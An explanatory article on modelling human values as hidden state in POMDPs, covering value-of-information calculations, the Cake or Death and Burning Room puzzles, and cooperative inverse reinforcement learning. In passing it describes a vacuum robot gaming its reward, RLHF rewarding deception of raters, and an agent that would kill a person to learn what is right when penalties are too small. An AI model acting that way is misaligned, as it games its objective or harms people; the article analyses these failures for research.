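# AI systems that treat human values as hidden and ask people about them: the partially observable decision model of value alignment

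## What does it mean to treat human values as something hidden that an AI can ask about?

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on what people care about. One formal approach assumes that the system does not know what that is. Designers include people's values in the system's model of the world as a fact it cannot observe directly, and the system gathers evidence about those values, partly by asking, before it acts. This approach uses the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical tool for choice under uncertainty.

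*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) describes a problem called the Burning Room, in which a household robot is told to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route leads through it and may destroy the robot. The long route avoids the flames, but the object has a 5% chance of burning before the robot reaches it. The owner would presumably rather keep the robot than save a can of soda, but the robot should go through the fire for a beloved pet. The robot does not know whether its owner values the object or the robot more. It can take the short route, take the long one, or ask first, which carries a small penalty.

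### The decision model

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes step-by-step choice by an agent that always sees exactly what situation it is in. It has five parts:

- a set of states, S
- a set of actions, A
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a), which scores each action in each state
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one

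A solution is a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every state. The best policy maximises the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + ⋯.

In a POMDP the agent no longer sees the full state. It receives observations instead, so the model needs two more parts: a set of possible observations Ω, and an observation function O(ω | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing ω when action a has led to the hidden state s′. One observation may fit several states, so the agent has to choose its actions based on everything it has done and observed so far. Abel and colleagues stress that the value of an action in a POMDP includes whatever the agent learns from it and can use later. A question can therefore be worth asking even though it only provides information.

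To turn this into a model of value alignment, the designer includes the owner's values in the hidden state. The value parameter θ specifies which outcomes the person or group values and how much. The full state is then a pair (w, θ), where w is the state of the physical world, and the reward becomes R(w, a; θ). The agent may observe w fully and still not know the reward for its actions. A query is an action whose main effect is to bring the agent an answer about θ, while leaving the fire, the object and the robot unchanged.

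| Part of the model | In the Burning Room |
|---|---|
| World state w | whether there is a fire; whether robot and object are intact; whether the object has reached the owner |
| Value parameter θ | whether the owner values the robot more than the object |
| Actions | short route, long route, ask |
| Rewards | 10 for a safe object by the short route, 6 by the long route; −10 if the object burns; −20 if the robot burns and the owner valued it more, −5 if the owner valued it less; −0.5 for asking |
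| Observations | the answer "robot", the answer "object", or no answer |

Only the reward for losing the robot depends on θ. It is either −20 or −5, and all the robot has to learn about its owner is which one applies.

"Values" is a loose word, and researchers have used θ to stand for several things. A preference is what one person would choose among given options, such as the robot over the soda can. A value is a more general standard for judging many options, such as safety or thrift. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow, regardless of what any one of them prefers. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines a value as a function that scores how well something accords with it, and a person's value system as a combination of those functions according to how much each value matters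 to that person.

Most of the models below give θ a single setting that stays fixed while the agent learns. This simplifies real values, which a 2025 review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, describes as multiple, competing, changing, sensitive to context and hard to express.

### Belief, answers and Bayes' rule

Since the agent cannot see θ, it works with a belief: a probability distribution over the possible settings of θ, along with anything else it cannot see. To revise the belief after an answer, it needs an answer model, which is its assumption about how likely each answer is, given the true values of the respondent (the person it asks). In POMDP terms, the answer model is simply the observation function for queries. Bayes' rule does the rest:

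new belief in θ = Pr(answer | query, θ) × old belief in θ ÷ total probability of that answer

Suppose the robot starts out 30% confident that its owner values the robot more than the object. It asks, and the owner says "the robot". Abel and colleagues assume that answers are always correct, so the robot's confidence would rise to 100%. But people mishear questions and answer in haste, so suppose instead that the owner gives the right answer nine times in ten, whichever answer is right. The probability that the owner prefers the robot and says so is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The probability that the owner prefers the object but says "the robot" is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The robot's confidence therefore rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. If the robot asked again and the errors were independent, the same answer would raise its confidence to 97%, and the opposite answer would return it to exactly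 30%.

This result depends heavily on the answer model. If the robot had assumed that its owner is right only six times in ten, the same reply would have raised its estimate from 30% to just 39%. The robot cannot tell from the reply alone which assumption is correct. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) allows each type of question to have its own rates of false "yes" and false "no" answers.

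A belief over two possible settings of θ is a single number, but nobody can write down the whole distribution over realistic settings. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) take θ to be the intent behind a user's request, stated in ordinary language. Their assistant uses a language model to propose a limited set of candidate intents and score how well each fits the conversation so far. This weighted set stands in for the full belief. For the answer model, they prompt a language model to play a user with one of the candidate intents and see what it replies.

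### Two other designs

The obvious alternative is to write the objective into the system before it starts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that before we rely on a machine we cannot effectively interfere with, we should make sure its built-in aim is "the purpose which we really desire." The paper also cites King Midas and a textbook vacuum robot rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

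Omissions from a reward function can do as much damage as mistakes in it. A robot trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a reward) takes no account of anything its designers left out of the reward function. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks things. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) gives two reasons to doubt that designers could just add the missing rewards. Listing every ethically relevant case would take a lot of work, if it is possible at all, and the right judgement changes with the situation, so a hand-written one can become wrong. Abel and colleagues find similar limits in systems built on explicit moral rules. MedEthEx, a program for medical dilemmas, learns from worked cases which duties outrank others,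 but its designers still have to supply the list of duties.

These complaints have force, and the hidden-value design only partly escapes them. The designer still has to specify the candidate settings of θ, the starting belief, the answer model, and the reward for each θ. The −20 and −5 in the Burning Room are written by hand, just as a rule would be. If the owner is mainly worried about smoke damage to the hallway, questions about robots and objects won't reveal that. But the designer can write down several candidates, and the AI can use evidence to choose among them.

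The other rival design, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learns first and optimises afterwards. People rate a system's responses, developers fit a reward model to the ratings, and they then train the system to score highly on that model. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, object that RLHF rewards deceptive behaviour because raters can be fooled, and that it does nothing to keep the assistant uncertain about what its user wants. Training an assistant to produce highly rated single replies encourages it to guess what the user wants rather than ask. Timing is also a problem because, according to *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when people know least about what information would help the agent.

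The difficulty remains when an AI watches people instead of collecting their ratings. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behavior, and the learner usually just observes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. The robot would learn more if it could ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

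The two-stage design gives up nothing if no further evidence about θ can arrive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the best an agent can then do is maximise the average reward under its belief. With a 50–50 belief, the household robot would count its own destruction as a loss of 12.5, halfway between 5 and 20, although that figure is wrong for every possible owner. Knowing that 12.5 is an average helps only if the robot can still learn something before committing itself. The two designs therefore differ when a user is available to answer and the system has been built to use the answers. RLHF does not rule out asking users questions, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite several methods that fine-tune language models to ask clarifying ones.

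### Where the idea came from

The oldest idea behind this approach is that the value of information can be measured. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, explained how in a 1966 article, "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard was criticizing the use of Claude Shannon's theory of communication for problems other than communication. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information. Howard proposed measuring the value of information to someone making a decision as the expected profit with the information minus the expected profit without it.

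His example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs, which lie anywhere between 0 and 1, or its competitors' lowest bid, which lies anywhere between 0 and 2. Knowing its costs exactly would raise its expected profit by 1/96, while knowing the lowest rival bid exactly would raise it by 27/96. The range for the rival bid is only twice as wide, but knowing that bid lets the company decide whether it wins the contract, which knowing its own costs does not.

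Boutilier applied this to preference elicitation, which means finding out what a user wants in order to decide on the user's behalf. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1 and never changes. Each query carries a penalty for things like the user's mental effort, and making a decision ends the process. Boutilier chose a POMDP because earlier methods estimated the value of each question separately. Such methods ask nothing if no single answer could change the decision, even when a series of answers would.

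*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) hides a person's goal, such as the dish they mean to cook or the computer folder they are looking for, instead of a utility function. Fern and colleagues had described an "assistant POMDP" of this kind in a 2007 conference paper. The assistant infers the goal mainly by watching what the person does. The model is like a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, in which the assistant can't see which MDP it is in. Although this looks much simpler than a general POMDP, Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means intractable for large problems, even when every action has a certain outcome.

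In 2016, two groups applied the idea to ethics and AI safety. Abel and colleagues made the hidden variable a "true" ethical utility function and solved two small dilemmas, the Burning Room and an older puzzle called Cake or Death. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second player who knows θ and shares the robot's reward, a setup researchers now call an assistance game.

Much of the work since then has tried to make assistance games work at larger scale. Laidlaw and colleagues count ten or fewer possible settings of θ in most earlier games. Their own assistant, which helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, faces more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The core method has changed little. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still keeps a Bayesian belief over candidate goals and updates it after each human action. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms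 for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the same two players repeat many times. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant works with open-ended language. It looks a step or so ahead and compares the value of asking with the value of acting now, rather than solving the POMDP exactly.

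## How does an agent work out whether a question is worth asking?

An agent that can ask about someone's values has two plans to compare: act now on the belief it has, or ask first and act on the answer. Howard's value of information is the difference between what the two earn on average. Let b be the agent's current belief, and let bᵣ be the belief that Bayes' rule gives after answer r to query q. Then:

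VOI(q) = Σᵣ Pr(r | q, b) · maxₐ E[R(a) | bᵣ] − maxₐ E[R(a) | b]

To compute the first term, the agent finds the best action after each possible answer and averages the resulting rewards, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. The second term is the reward it expects from the best action available now. If the agent may ask only one question, it should ask whenever VOI(q) is larger than the cost of q.

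### Why a free answer never hurts

Suppose the question costs nothing, and let a* be the best action on the current belief. The agent could ask, ignore the answer and take a* anyway. On average this would earn exactly what a* earns now, because the beliefs the agent might hold after the answer average out to the belief it holds already:

Σᵣ Pr(r | q, b) · E[R(a*) | bᵣ] = E[R(a*) | b]

But after each answer r, the agent takes the best action for bᵣ, which does at least as well as a*. The first term of VOI(q) is therefore at least as large as the second, so VOI(q) can't be negative. It is zero when a* is still a best action after every possible answer, so a question has value only if some answer could change what the agent does.

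The statistician I. J. Good published this argument in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why, if two probabilities are each correct given their own evidence, we should prefer to act on the one based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in L. J. Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey found in a Cambridge archive in 1986, and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

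The guarantee has conditions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". The proof assumes one agent that updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. It also assumes that asking changes only what the agent knows, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the fire spreads while the robot waits for a reply. Even when asking changes nothing else, the agent computes the average with its own answer model, and if that model is wrong, the question can actually leave it worse off.

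### Cake or Death

Cake or Death is the smallest example. An agent doesn't know whether it is right to bake people cakes or to kill them, and it gives each possibility a 50% chance. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion who knows the answer. The puzzle is absurd on purpose, since the agent has no moral sense to fall back on besides its belief about θ. Abel and colleagues write it as a POMDP with these parts:

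- **States:** "cake" (baking is right), "death" (killing is right), and an end state
- **Actions:** bake, kill, ask
- **Observations:** the answer "cake", the answer "death", or nothing
- **Transitions:** asking leaves the state as it was; baking or killing leads to the end state
- **Rewards:** 1 for baking if the state is "cake", 3 for killing if the state is "death", and 0 for everything else, including asking
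- **Answer model:** the companion is always right

Only three plans matter:

- Bake at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- Kill at once: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- Ask, then do what the companion says is right: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

The answer is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and costs nothing, so the agent asks. (The agent in the original puzzle, *Cake, or death!*, avoids asking, because it scores its future choices by its present mixture of values.)

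The result depends on the starting belief. Let p be the agent's probability that killing is right. Killing is worth 3p and baking is worth 1 − p, so the agent switches from baking to killing when p rises past 1/4. A perfect answer is worth 3p below that point and 1 − p above it. A question is therefore worth most when the agent is indifferent between the actions. Here its value peaks at 0.75 when p is 1/4, even though the agent is most unsure about θ at p = 1/2.

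Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate this with a graph that works for any POMDP with a fixed number of steps. The graph plots the expected reward of each plan against the agent's belief. Each plan gives a straight line, and the upper edge of the lines is the best the agent can do at each belief. In Cake or Death without the option to ask, this edge is a lopsided V with its lowest point at p = 1/4. An answer moves the belief left or right, and the average of the two new heights is never below the old height. If both new beliefs lie on the same arm of the V, the average equals the old height, so the answer is worth nothing.

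### When the answers may be wrong

A companion that makes mistakes gives the right answer with probability q, whether that answer is "cake" or "death". The calculation treats q as known. After the answer "death" the agent kills, as it would have done without asking, so asking can help only if the answer "cake" leads it to bake. After "cake", baking is worth q and killing is worth 3(1 − q), so baking is better only if q is above 0.75.

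| Accuracy of the answer | Bake after "cake" | Kill after "cake" | Value of asking once | Gain over killing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 |

When the companion's accuracy is 0.75 or lower, a single answer is worthless. It still changes the agent's belief, but the agent kills three people whichever answer it gets.

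A wrong model of how people answer can also lead the agent to ask when it shouldn't. Suppose the companion is right only six times in ten, but the agent treats every answer as correct. It will expect to earn 2 by asking, but on average it will earn 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 = 1.2, which is less than the 1.5 it would earn by not asking.

An agent that knows the accuracy is 0.7 gains nothing from one answer, but it can gain from two if their errors are independent. The probability of hearing "cake" both times is 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.29. The agent is then about 84% sure that baking is right. Baking is worth about 0.84 and killing about 0.47, so it bakes. In every other case it kills, as it would without asking. The gain from asking twice is therefore 0.29 × (0.84 − 0.47), or about 0.11.

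An agent that looks only one question ahead will miss this and kill at once. A better plan is to ask once and ask again only if the first answer is "cake". This takes one and a half questions on average, so it is better than killing at once as long as the penalty for each question is less than about 0.07. If the agent computes the one-step rule correctly, the rule can make it stop asking too soon, but never makes it ask when acting at once would have been better, because the option to ask more can only add value.

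Boutilier built a case where looking only one question ahead loses the user a lot of expected utility. A system must choose among seven decisions for a user. One is safe and gives an outcome the user values at about 0.75. Each of the other six leads with equal probability to one of two neighbouring outcomes, out of six arranged in a ring. The system knows that the user loves one neighbouring pair (about 0.95 each) and dislikes the other four outcomes (about 0.05 each), but it doesn't know which pair. One reliable answer can at best narrow the six possible pairs to two. Choosing one of those two has an expected utility of 0.725, just below the safe 0.75, so a system that looks one question ahead asks nothing and takes the safe decision. But at most three well-chosen questions would identify the pair and raise the user's expected utility to 0.95. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 for each question,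 so, ignoring occasional wrong answers, asking would gain 0.20 and lose about 0.05.

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that the first bit of information can be worth nothing and later bits a lot. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that each action is best over a whole region of beliefs, so information that barely moves the agent's belief will usually leave it in the same region and the agent's choice unchanged. But Whitmeyer also shows that even a very small amount of information is worth something if the agent gets the most useful information of that amount.

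Cake or Death shows the difference between how much information a reply carries and how much it is worth to the agent. Suppose one companion answers with accuracy 0.7, while another says "I don't know" nine times out of ten and otherwise gives the right answer for certain. On Shannon's measure, the first companion's reply carries more information, 0.12 bits to 0.10. But that reply is worth nothing, while the second companion's is worth 0.05, because one time in ten it tells the agent the right answer for certain. If a designer can choose between a question that everyone answers vaguely and one that only a few people can answer, but reliably, the second may well be better.

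The same effect matters when an agent must divide a limited number of questions among many options. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* studies how to pick the best of several alternatives from noisy measurements. It finds that when many alternatives look identical at the start, it is often better to ignore some of them completely than to measure them all equally. A little evidence about every option may not be enough to change any decision.

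The number of answers an agent needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use as their main example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again. Its best plan is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, it needs a difference of five. A difference of four would make the agent 92% sure, which would be enough to open a door if this were its last move, but with more moves left it does better to listen again.

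### The Burning Room

The Burning Room adds a safe alternative and a penalty for asking. If there is no fire, the short route earns a reward of 10 whatever the owner values, so the robot gains nothing by asking about those values. If there is a fire, the robot has a 70% chance of burning on the short route, while the long route carries a 5% risk to the object.

In the fire case, Abel and colleagues give the long route a value of 5.7. They give the short route a value of −11 if the owner values the robot more and 6.5 if the owner values the object more. They conclude that the robot should ask, but that depends on the odds of each preference, which they don't specify. At even odds and without discounting, asking first is worth −0.5 + (5.7 + 6.5)/2 = 5.6, slightly less than the 5.7 from always taking the long route. With these values, asking beats the long route only if the robot puts the chance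 that the owner values it more below 37.5%.

The printed values are also inconsistent. The −11 equals 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20), so in that calculation a robot that burns delivers nothing. The 6.5 equals 10 + 0.7 × (−5), so in that one the object arrives safely even if the robot burns. The 5.7 equals 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the penalty of 10 for an object that burns on the long route. With the penalty, the long route is worth 5.2.

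The table shows every figure recomputed under each of the two assumptions about the object. Each figure is the sum of the rewards that apply, assuming the owner's possible values are equally likely.

| In a fire | Printed values | Object survives if the robot burns | Object burns with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, owner values robot more | −11 | −4 | −18 |
| Short route, owner values object more | 6.5 | 6.5 | −7.5 |
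| Long route | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Always short, even odds | −2.25 | 1.25 | −12.75 |
| Ask first, even odds | 5.6 | 5.35 | 4.7 |

If the object survives, asking is better by 5.35 to 5.2, and the paper's conclusion holds. If the object burns along with the robot, the long route is better for either kind of owner, so asking only loses 0.5. Whether the robot should ask about its owner's values therefore depends on whether the object would survive, a physical detail unrelated to those values.

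In the version where the object survives, the answer is worth 0.65 at even odds, so the robot would ask if the penalty for asking were 0.5 but not if it were 0.7. The decision also depends on the robot's prior. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot should take the short route without asking if it thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that the owner values the object more. If it thinks the chance is above about 62%, it should take the long route without asking. It should ask only when its estimate is between those two thresholds.

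The margin is so thin that small changes in the model reverse the decision. If rewards one step later count for less than about 97% of their value, the delay alone makes asking a mistake. At even odds, the owner also has to be right more than 97% of the time for a single question to be worth asking. Even an owner who is right nine times in ten isn't worth asking. A second question wouldn't help, because it would subtract another 0.5 from the reward even if the answer were perfect.

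Whether higher stakes make asking more worthwhile depends on what the agent would do without asking. Suppose the penalty for losing a valued robot is 200 instead of 20. At even odds the answer is still worth 0.65, because a robot that doesn't ask takes the long route and never runs the risk. The answer has a 50% chance of showing that the short route is acceptable, which would gain 1.3. The larger penalty changes the behaviour of a robot that was ready to take the short route. It now needs to be more than 99.6% sure that the owner prefers the object before it goes into the fire without asking, whereas 95% was enough before.

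### Would the agent do harm in order to learn?

The agent won't gather information if the penalty for doing so is large enough. Abel and colleagues see this as a safety benefit. They argue that the agent would not perform "horrible medical experiments" on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical.

The argument works if the model already contains a large enough penalty for the experiment and the agent already takes seriously the possibility that the penalty applies. Neither condition is guaranteed. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that gather information and actions that change the world, so the agent judges an experiment on a person by its expected reward, like any other action.

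Suppose that in Cake or Death the companion is away, and the agent can learn what is right only by killing one person and seeing how others react. In the published version, killing wrongly scores 0, the same as doing nothing. The experiment therefore has no penalty and yields information worth 0.5, so the agent carries it out.

Suppose the agent loses x for each person it kills wrongly, and the experiment itself earns nothing if killing turns out to be right. At even odds, the experiment followed by the right action is worth 0.5 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × 3 = 2 − 0.5x, while baking a cake at once is worth 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the experiment until x passes 3, three times the value of a cake. If it expects to face the same choice 100 times, it can use what it learned each time, so it prefers the experiment until x passes 300.

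This behavior therefore results from the numbers used, not from the formalism itself. An agent that values information correctly will give up more to get it the more often it can use it, and an agent with a long future can use it very often. Designers who want a firm prohibition have to remove the action or set a penalty greater than any possible total of later gains.

### How hard the calculation is

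One can list the sensible plans for these puzzles by hand, but not in general, because a plan has to specify what to do after every possible series of observations. Cake or Death has three actions and three observations, so there are 3 one-step plans, 3 × 3³ = 81 two-step plans, about 1.6 million three-step plans and more than 10¹⁹ four-step plans. Nearly all of them are useless, and good algorithms discard most without evaluating them. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues reported in 1998 that their exact method became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

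Faster computers don't remove the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the agent can't see the full state. When it can, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a POMDP runs forever with discounted rewards, it is undecidable whether any policy reaches a given value, which means that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't help in general either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy close to the best one, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are false.

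A fixed θ helps planning less than one might hope, as Fern and colleagues found for hidden goals. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study agents that face one of several possible environments without knowing which, and aim for the best result in the worst of them. If each environment stands for a possible owner, this is a cautious version of the same problem. It is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps, even if the agent sees the physical state perfectly. Reliable answers make planning easier, but it remains hard: the problem is still NP-complete when no action or observation involves chance.

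Planning can be easier for agents with few candidate values. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, consider problems in which, at every step and in every state, a guess based on the latest observation alone identifies the hidden state with probability at least ρ. Over a long enough run of steps, at least one guess is almost certainly right. The planner can track the probabilities for when the last correct guess occurred, and use them in place of the full history. This yields a policy within any chosen error ε of the best. The running time is the problem's size raised to a power proportional to log(H/ε)/ρ, where H is the number of steps.

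Suppose the agent sees the physical world perfectly and has N candidate settings of θ. Any observation then fits at most N full states, and a blind guess among them is right with probability 1/N, so the theorem applies with ρ = 1/N before the agent has asked anything. The theorem ties rewards to observations, so it fits best where acting ends the problem, as in Cake or Death. The guarantee is useful for two or three kinds of owner, but the power grows in proportion to N, which makes the guarantee meaningless for the Minecraft assistant with its 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

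In practice designers approximate the value of a question, which introduces errors. For a problem with four outcomes, Boutilier's program spent over three hours on the main part of its advance calculations, and could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. It usually asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones because its estimates of a question's value were too rough. On the ring of six outcomes, it sometimes kept asking after it knew enough to pick the best decision. The one-step rule that many language-model assistants use takes much less computation, but it asks too few questions, because it gives up on questions that would have been worth asking together.

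## What changes when the person answering also reasons about the AI?

In Cake or Death, the companion is passive and gives each possible answer to the agent's question with a fixed probability. But a person who knows that a robot is trying to work out what she wants can choose her words and actions to help it, and her best choice depends on how she expects the robot to interpret them. An assistance game models this by making the person a second player.

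### The game and two ways to reduce it to a POMDP

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who call the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), start from an ordinary MDP, with states S and discount factor γ, and change or add these parts:
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depends on both actions
- a set Θ of possible value parameters, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players share
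- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ), which both players know

At the start, the human learns θ and the robot does not. At each step, both see the world state, act, and see what the other did. The game has no special reward for teaching or asking, so such moves are worth making only if they raise the shared reward later.

There are two ways to turn this into a POMDP. One is to fix the human's policy, so that she takes action a_H with a known probability π(a_H | s, θ). She then becomes part of the robot's environment, and only the robot's actions are left to choose. Each of her actions is an observation that gives the robot evidence about θ. Her policy extends the earlier answer model from her replies to everything she does. Laidlaw and colleagues call the result an "assistance POMDP".

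This works only if she doesn't adapt to the robot. If she plans around the robot's belief, the probability of each of her actions depends on the robot's plan, but an ordinary POMDP needs those probabilities in advance.

The other way is to plan for both players at once, using an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "if you want soup, chop tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, slice bread". The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator learns from what she does. This is a POMDP with one decision-maker and |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for any pair of policies in the game, some policy for the coordinator earns the same reward. The best pair of policies therefore needs only the current world state and the robot's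 belief about θ, not the whole history.

Cooperative problems in which each player keeps receiving private information are NEXP-complete, and NEXP is thought to be a much harder class than PSPACE. The assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns once.

The coordinator, though, is a fiction that stands for a human and a robot who agree on everything before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such an agreement "clearly infeasible in reality". If several pairs of policies are equally good, the human and robot may do badly together when they follow policies from different pairs.

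### Teaching is better than just doing the task

When a robot learns by watching a person and then works alone, most methods assume that the person demonstrates like an expert, doing whatever earns the most reward at that moment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main result is a proof that such demonstrations can be the wrong way to teach, even when the robot expects them.

The proof uses a game about office supplies. The human makes either two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this will respond to two staples by making 90 staples, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

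Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, and the robot then makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each item, they are worth only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The second choice loses 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from the robot's output. By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

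Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the expected total only modestly, from 69 to about 69.27, because most values of θ make the preference obvious anyway. But a robot that could read θ directly would add only 0.28 to the original 69, so a single well-chosen action achieves nearly all of the possible gain.

The paper then tests the idea in simulation on a grid with areas of higher and lower reward. A simulated human steers for the first half of the game while the robot watches. The robot is then put down at a random spot and has to steer by itself. It learns with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method which assumes that people are more likely to take paths with higher reward. The expert simply maximises reward during the demonstration. The teacher picks the path τ with the highest value of:

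φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) counts the grid features that the path τ passes through, and φ_θ is the counts the robot would expect, on average, from someone whose values are θ. The first term is the reward along the path, and the second is a penalty for misleading the robot, weighted by η.

In the paper's illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The teacher visited both areas of high reward. The experiment compared the expert and the teacher on 500 random settings of θ, with 3 features and with 10. It measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ, and it measured the estimate's error in two ways. The robot did better on all three measures when it learned from the teacher (F > 962, p < 0.0001 for each). With 500 simulated pairs, these figures make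 chance an unlikely explanation but don't show how large the advantage is.

A follow-up varied how close to perfect the robot expected the human's behaviour to be. The human taught best when the robot expected something between random and perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what the human does. Expecting perfection also makes the robot hard to teach, because many different values lead to the same perfect path, so the human can't show which ones they hold.

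No people took part, and the simulated teacher had an exact model of how the robot learned. The result is therefore about what a person has reason to do, and it doesn't show whether people actually do it.

### Cheaper solutions and imperfect humans

Planning for both players takes a lot of computation because the coordinator must choose among rules for the human, and there are |A_H| to the power |Θ| of them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to avoid listing them. In its example, a human and a robot cook together, and only the human knows which dish she wants. At each step, each prepares one ingredient or none. With two ingredients and six recipes, each player has three actions, so the coordinator has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options at every step.

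The method relies on the fact that the human knows everything. POMDP algorithms work backwards from the last step, and a plan for the robot already specifies how it will respond to each thing the human might do. For any θ, the algorithm can therefore look up where each human action would lead and keep only the best one. If the robot's plan is to take action a_R now and then follow plan v(a_H) after seeing a_H, its value is:

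V(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over a_H of E[value of v(a_H) in the next state, given θ]

The planner now searches over three robot actions instead of 2,187 combinations, and Malik and colleagues prove that the answer is still optimal.

| Recipes (two ingredients) | Standard exact method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
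| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients increased the computing time more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method was still running after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

The same change lets the algorithm account for human error. Instead of taking the maximum value over her actions, it can take an average, weighted by how likely she is to choose each action. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the action with the highest value. The algorithm no longer requires her to be rational, but the robot still has to know how irrational she is.

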